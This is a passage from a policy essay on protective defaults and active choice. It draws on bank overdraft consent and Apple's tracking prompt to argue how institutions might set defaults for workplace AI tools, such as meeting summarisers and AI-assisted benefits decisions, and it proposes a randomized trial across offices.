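Banks could also replace the default with an active choice by requiring new customers to tick yes or no on a bank-designed form when they opened an account. New customers agreed more often than existing ones, which the CFPB thinks was probably because staff could ask them in person. Whatever the reason, an active choice is a weak protection if the seller controls how it is presented.

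Willis concludes that a protective default will probably fail when a firm strongly opposes it and can reach the people choosing, and those people find the choice confusing and are unsure what they want. The firm's motive seems to matter a great deal. A similar rule required credit card companies to get customers' consent before charging them for going over their credit limit. Other restrictions effectively capped that charge at $35 a month, and most companies decided consent was no longer worth pursuing.

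### Apple's tracking prompt

Apple's experience shows that a default can last even when many companies want people to change it. Since April 2021, an iPhone app that wants to track someone across other companies' apps and websites has had to ask permission first, in a standard two-button box. If the person refuses, or the app never asks, Apple withholds the identifier that advertisers use for tracking. Previously, apps could use the identifier unless the person found the setting to turn it off.

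*Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* (Kraft, Skiera and Koschella, 2023) found that the trackable share of US advertising traffic on Apple devices fell from 73% to 18%, and estimated that this cost publishers 21% of their advertising revenue from Apple users. App makers therefore wanted users to agree, as the banks had, but they had much less control over how they asked. Apple fixed the design of the dialog box, prohibited apps from asking again after a refusal, and enforced each refusal itself. App makers could choose only when to ask and what purpose to state. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2026) adds that users can block apps from asking at all.

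Refusals stayed common. Adjust (2025), which sells advertising measurement, reported that 35% of users who saw the prompt in spring 2025 allowed tracking, up from 34.5% a year earlier. Its competitor AppsFlyer put consent at 50%, according to Advanced Television's *Data* (2025). The 18% figure is lower partly because it includes people whom apps never asked.

Apple's revenue did not depend on people saying yes to other companies' apps, but Apple was not neutral, because it sells advertising and wrote a friendlier prompt for its own ads. In *ATT vs. Personalized Ads*, Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) showed 11,000 iPhone users in the US and UK one of the two prompts at random. Only 13% said they would agree to the prompt for other companies, compared with 25% for Apple's. The answers were hypothetical, and two of the researchers worked for Meta, which opposes the prompt's effects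 on advertising. Still, the result shows how much wording and layout can matter when the choice is formally the same.

Competition regulators have since objected. Germany's found that Apple favoured its own apps (Reuters, *Apple To Change App Data Consent Rules, German Regulator Says*, 2026). Apple agreed to remove "possibly discouraging symbols and wording" (regulator's statement, quoted in Tsai, *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany*, 2026). The German terms, which last seven years, also let apps ask again for consent after people have refused (Rijo, *Apple's German ATT deal lets apps re-ask users who already said no*, 2026). In October, Poland's regulator ordered changes too, because other publishers faced consent steps that Apple's advertising avoided (Warsaw Business Journal, *UOKiK intervenes in Apple's App Tracking Transparency policy*, 2026). When a company protects people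 from its competitors' products but not from its own, regulators have a good reason to intervene, and the protection may weaken as a result.

### What would make a default last at work

Workplace AI looks more like the overdraft case. Microsoft sells Copilot and also controls the programs and consoles where customers decide whether to have it. Those decisions are spread over several settings, and many institutions don't yet know how much the product would help them. This meets all of Willis's conditions for failure, and software vendors can also change the default themselves, which the banks could not. Administrators are better equipped than bank customers to resist, but only if they have time to review the settings.

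A small calculation shows why repeated requests are a problem. Suppose a vendor asks every month whether an office wants to turn on a feature, and each time 5% of the offices still without it agree. After n requests, the share that has agreed is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^n

That is 5% after one request, 46% after a year and 84% after three years. In practice the growth would slow, since the offices that keep refusing are the hardest to persuade. But the calculation does reflect that a yes lasts until someone revokes it, while a no lasts only until the next request.

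A protective default should therefore last longer if the vendor may ask only once in a long period. American tax rules already limit tax preparers to asking a customer once for permission to use tax information for marketing. Permission could also expire, so that a yes is temporary as well as a no, but not so often that people renew it without thinking. Willis considers requiring consent before every overdraft and expects that banks would have added a box for people to tick out of habit. A yearly renewal is less likely to become automatic if the manager sees figures on use and errors each time.

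It would also help if whoever controls the setting gained little when users agreed to change it. A government purchasing department could write its preferred settings into a contract and forbid the vendor to change them without written agreement. The buyer would then have some of the control that Apple had over apps. A small firm lacks that bargaining power and would need a regulator or a large customer to get the same terms for everyone.

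People also have to be able to tolerate the default. Banks used marketing to make refusal tiresome, and a vendor could do the same by withholding unrelated features from customers who refuse AI. People sometimes give up a protection without any pressure from a seller. Many Claude Code users turned off permission checks because the prompts interrupted their work. People are likely to turn off any protection that interrupts them every few minutes.

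Finally, the institution needs a record of who agreed, when and to what. In one survey, over half of the people who had paid an overdraft fee on a card purchase or cash withdrawal did not think they had ever agreed to overdraft coverage. Years later, examiners found that some institutions could not produce evidence of consent, according to the CFPB. The equivalent with an AI agent would be an office that cannot say who allowed the agent to send decisions to the public.

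These conditions amount to a lot of regulation. Willis points out that rules on how firms present a choice are costly to enforce and, in the United States, may conflict with constitutional protection for commercial speech. If a legislature already knows that a person should approve every decision to stop someone's benefits, it is simpler to require that approval than to set a default and then defend it.

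### When to set a default and when to require a choice

Carroll and colleagues, who compared active choice with opt-in pension enrolment, also modelled when an employer should require a decision and when it should set a default. In their model, requiring a decision works best when people want different things and tend to procrastinate, because any single default would suit few of them and the rest would be slow to leave it. A default works better when most people need similar things, or when they know too little to choose well.

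*Rethinking Nudge* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2020) distinguishes the mechanical cost of leaving a default, such as finding a setting and clicking it, from the information cost, which is the effort of learning whether leaving is wise. A high mechanical cost keeps people at the default, but a high information cost may not, because people can opt out without learning whether they should. The paper calls this "uninformed opt-out". It reports that about 60% of employees opted out of a default pension contribution of zero and a similar share opted out of a default of 3%, and it argues that much of this movement was uninformed.

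Many AI settings are easy to change but hard to evaluate. An administrator can connect an assistant to outside tools in seconds but might need weeks to find out what it would do with confidential files. Hiding the setting would slow the administrator down without making the decision better informed. Requiring the administrator to choose on the first day would produce a quick decision that was just as uninformed.

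A trial period makes it easier to learn about an option, which is also the reasoning behind the delayed choice screen for web search. The right length depends on what people need to learn. Willis cites a study of Australians who could not borrow for three years after bankruptcy. Most of them thought the change took six to twelve months to sink in and alter their behaviour. Two weeks may be long enough to judge a search engine, but it is too short to notice that caseworkers are losing a skill.

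An institution can be open about why it has chosen a default. A review of 61 studies, *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* (Lemken, 2021), found that defaults worked about as well when people were told their purpose. Managers could therefore explain to staff why a feature is off without expecting them all to turn it on.

Both theories are easiest to apply when the people choosing also bear the consequences. That is roughly true of a meeting tool, but not of software that helps decide other people's claims.

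### A meeting summariser and a benefits decision

Active choice after a trial suits automatic meeting summaries well, because teams differ in how much they want them and can learn most of what they need to know by trying them. Participants can usually correct mistakes because they were at the meeting. The administrator would keep the feature off until someone had checked where the recordings go. Each team could then try it for a month, with the host starting it each time and leaving it off in a few meetings for comparison. Afterwards, the team would have to say whether to keep it, and the permission might expire after a year. The feature could stay off in disciplinary meetings throughout, since the person with the most at stake may be in no position to object.

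When an office uses AI to help decide disability benefits, the office saves time, but the claimant suffers if the decision is wrong. Caseworkers' preferences, even well-informed ones, are therefore a poor guide to what the default should be. A sensible default would require a caseworker to approve any refusal or stopped payment. In at least a random sample of cases, the caseworker would also have to record a view before seeing the AI's recommendation. Drafting routine letters would need less protection.

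The office would also decide some claims entirely without AI. This would keep the forms, instructions and staff knowledge in use, so the office would have something to fall back on if the software failed. The extra work might be manageable. To take invented figures, if the office handles 1,000 cases a week and AI saves 15 minutes on each, doing one case in twenty by hand would add 12.5 hours of work a week, about a third of one full-time job.

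Local managers would be tempted to drop these settings when a backlog grew, so the ministry should control them. A manager who wants to suspend them should have to ask the ministry and give an end date.

### What caution costs

Keeping useful tools off by default means fewer people get them. Opt-in pensions had the same drawback for employees who wanted to save but put off joining. Suppose a benefits office has 100 staff, 33 of whom would use an assistant regularly and each save 19 minutes a day, the estimate from the Department for Work and Pensions trial. Over 220 working days, the office would lose about 2,300 hours by waiting a year. Part of that loss would fall on claimants, who would wait longer.

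Protective defaults can also preserve bad decisions. Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied would have made better bail decisions if they had overruled the algorithm less. Requiring human approval does little good if the human makes the result worse, so an institution should check whether that is happening before it relies on approval as a safeguard.

Staff may also turn to tools their employer has not approved, as some American defence personnel did before GenAI.mil existed. An office that blocks every assistant may record little AI use while its employees put confidential documents into personal accounts. This is a strong reason to offer at least one approved tool, but a much weaker reason to turn on every new connector or let agents act alone, because employees cannot easily reproduce those powers with a personal chatbot account.

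People also stop reading prompts. Willis expected repeated warnings about online tracking to be useful only until people got used to them, and Anthropic's testers similarly grew less careful. Each additional request for approval probably makes the others less effective, so an institution should save these requests for actions that would be hard to reverse.

The public argument in 2026 has mostly been about consumer products. After Meta paused an AI image tool for Instagram, Here & Now's *Opt in or opt out?* (2026) discussed whether AI features should stay off until people ask for them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, asks for less in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026). It argues that people should always be able to refuse to have their data used for training, and it would like them to be able to remove AI features, but this would still leave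 AI on for everyone who does nothing.

Vendors usually reply that opt-in delays improvements, as GitHub argued about new models. EFF also accepts that AI tools generally become more accurate and useful with more training data. These benefits are real, but they are better reasons to update an approved model automatically than to give software access to new records.

### A trial that would settle the question

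No study described here shows whether protective defaults keep an institution able to work without AI. A large agency could test this while introducing an AI assistant for casework by randomly assigning its offices to three groups. In the first group, the assistant would be on from the first day. In the second, it would be off until the office manager turned it on. In the third, offices would try it for three months and then have to choose whether to keep it. Everyone in an office would need the same setting, because colleagues copy and help one another.

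Within each group, half the offices would receive the vendor's usual prompts and sales messages, and the agency would block these for the other half. This would test Willis's argument. If the off setting lasts only where the vendor cannot promote the product, persuasion defeats it. If it disappears equally fast in both halves, staff probably wanted the tool.

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
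| Use | Software records of the share of cases in which staff used AI output |
| Errors | Reviewers decide a random sample of cases again, without knowing which group they came from |
| Skills | Caseworkers decide comparable sets of old cases without AI, before the trial and after a year |
| Ability to work without the tool | The agency switches it off for a week after a year and records delays, errors and time per case |

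The agency would need many offices. In Dillon and colleagues' trial, where someone worked explained 25.6% of the variation in individual use. If the same were true here, 30 workers in one office would provide only as much information about average use as 3.6 unrelated workers:

30 / (1 + 29 × 0.256) ≈ 3.6

The agency would need about 95 offices of that size in each of the three groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 37% and 27% in regular use. It would need more offices to compare the halves with and without sales messages. Errors might vary less between offices than use does, but serious errors are rarer, so the reviewers would need a large sample of cases.

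If the offices that began with AI on made fewer errors and coped just as well during the week without it, starting with AI off would have exposed claimants to more errors with little benefit to them. If the offices that began with AI on used it more but fell badly behind when it was off, that would be good evidence that the default had increased dependence. If use was the same everywhere by the end of the year, the default had probably affected only how soon offices started using AI.

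The agency should plan staffing for the week without AI and exempt urgent claims, so that nobody loses a payment because of the experiment. A year is also short for measuring skills, because most staff will still have learned the job without AI. The agency should test newcomers separately and repeat the week without AI in later years, when more of the staff will have always worked with AI.
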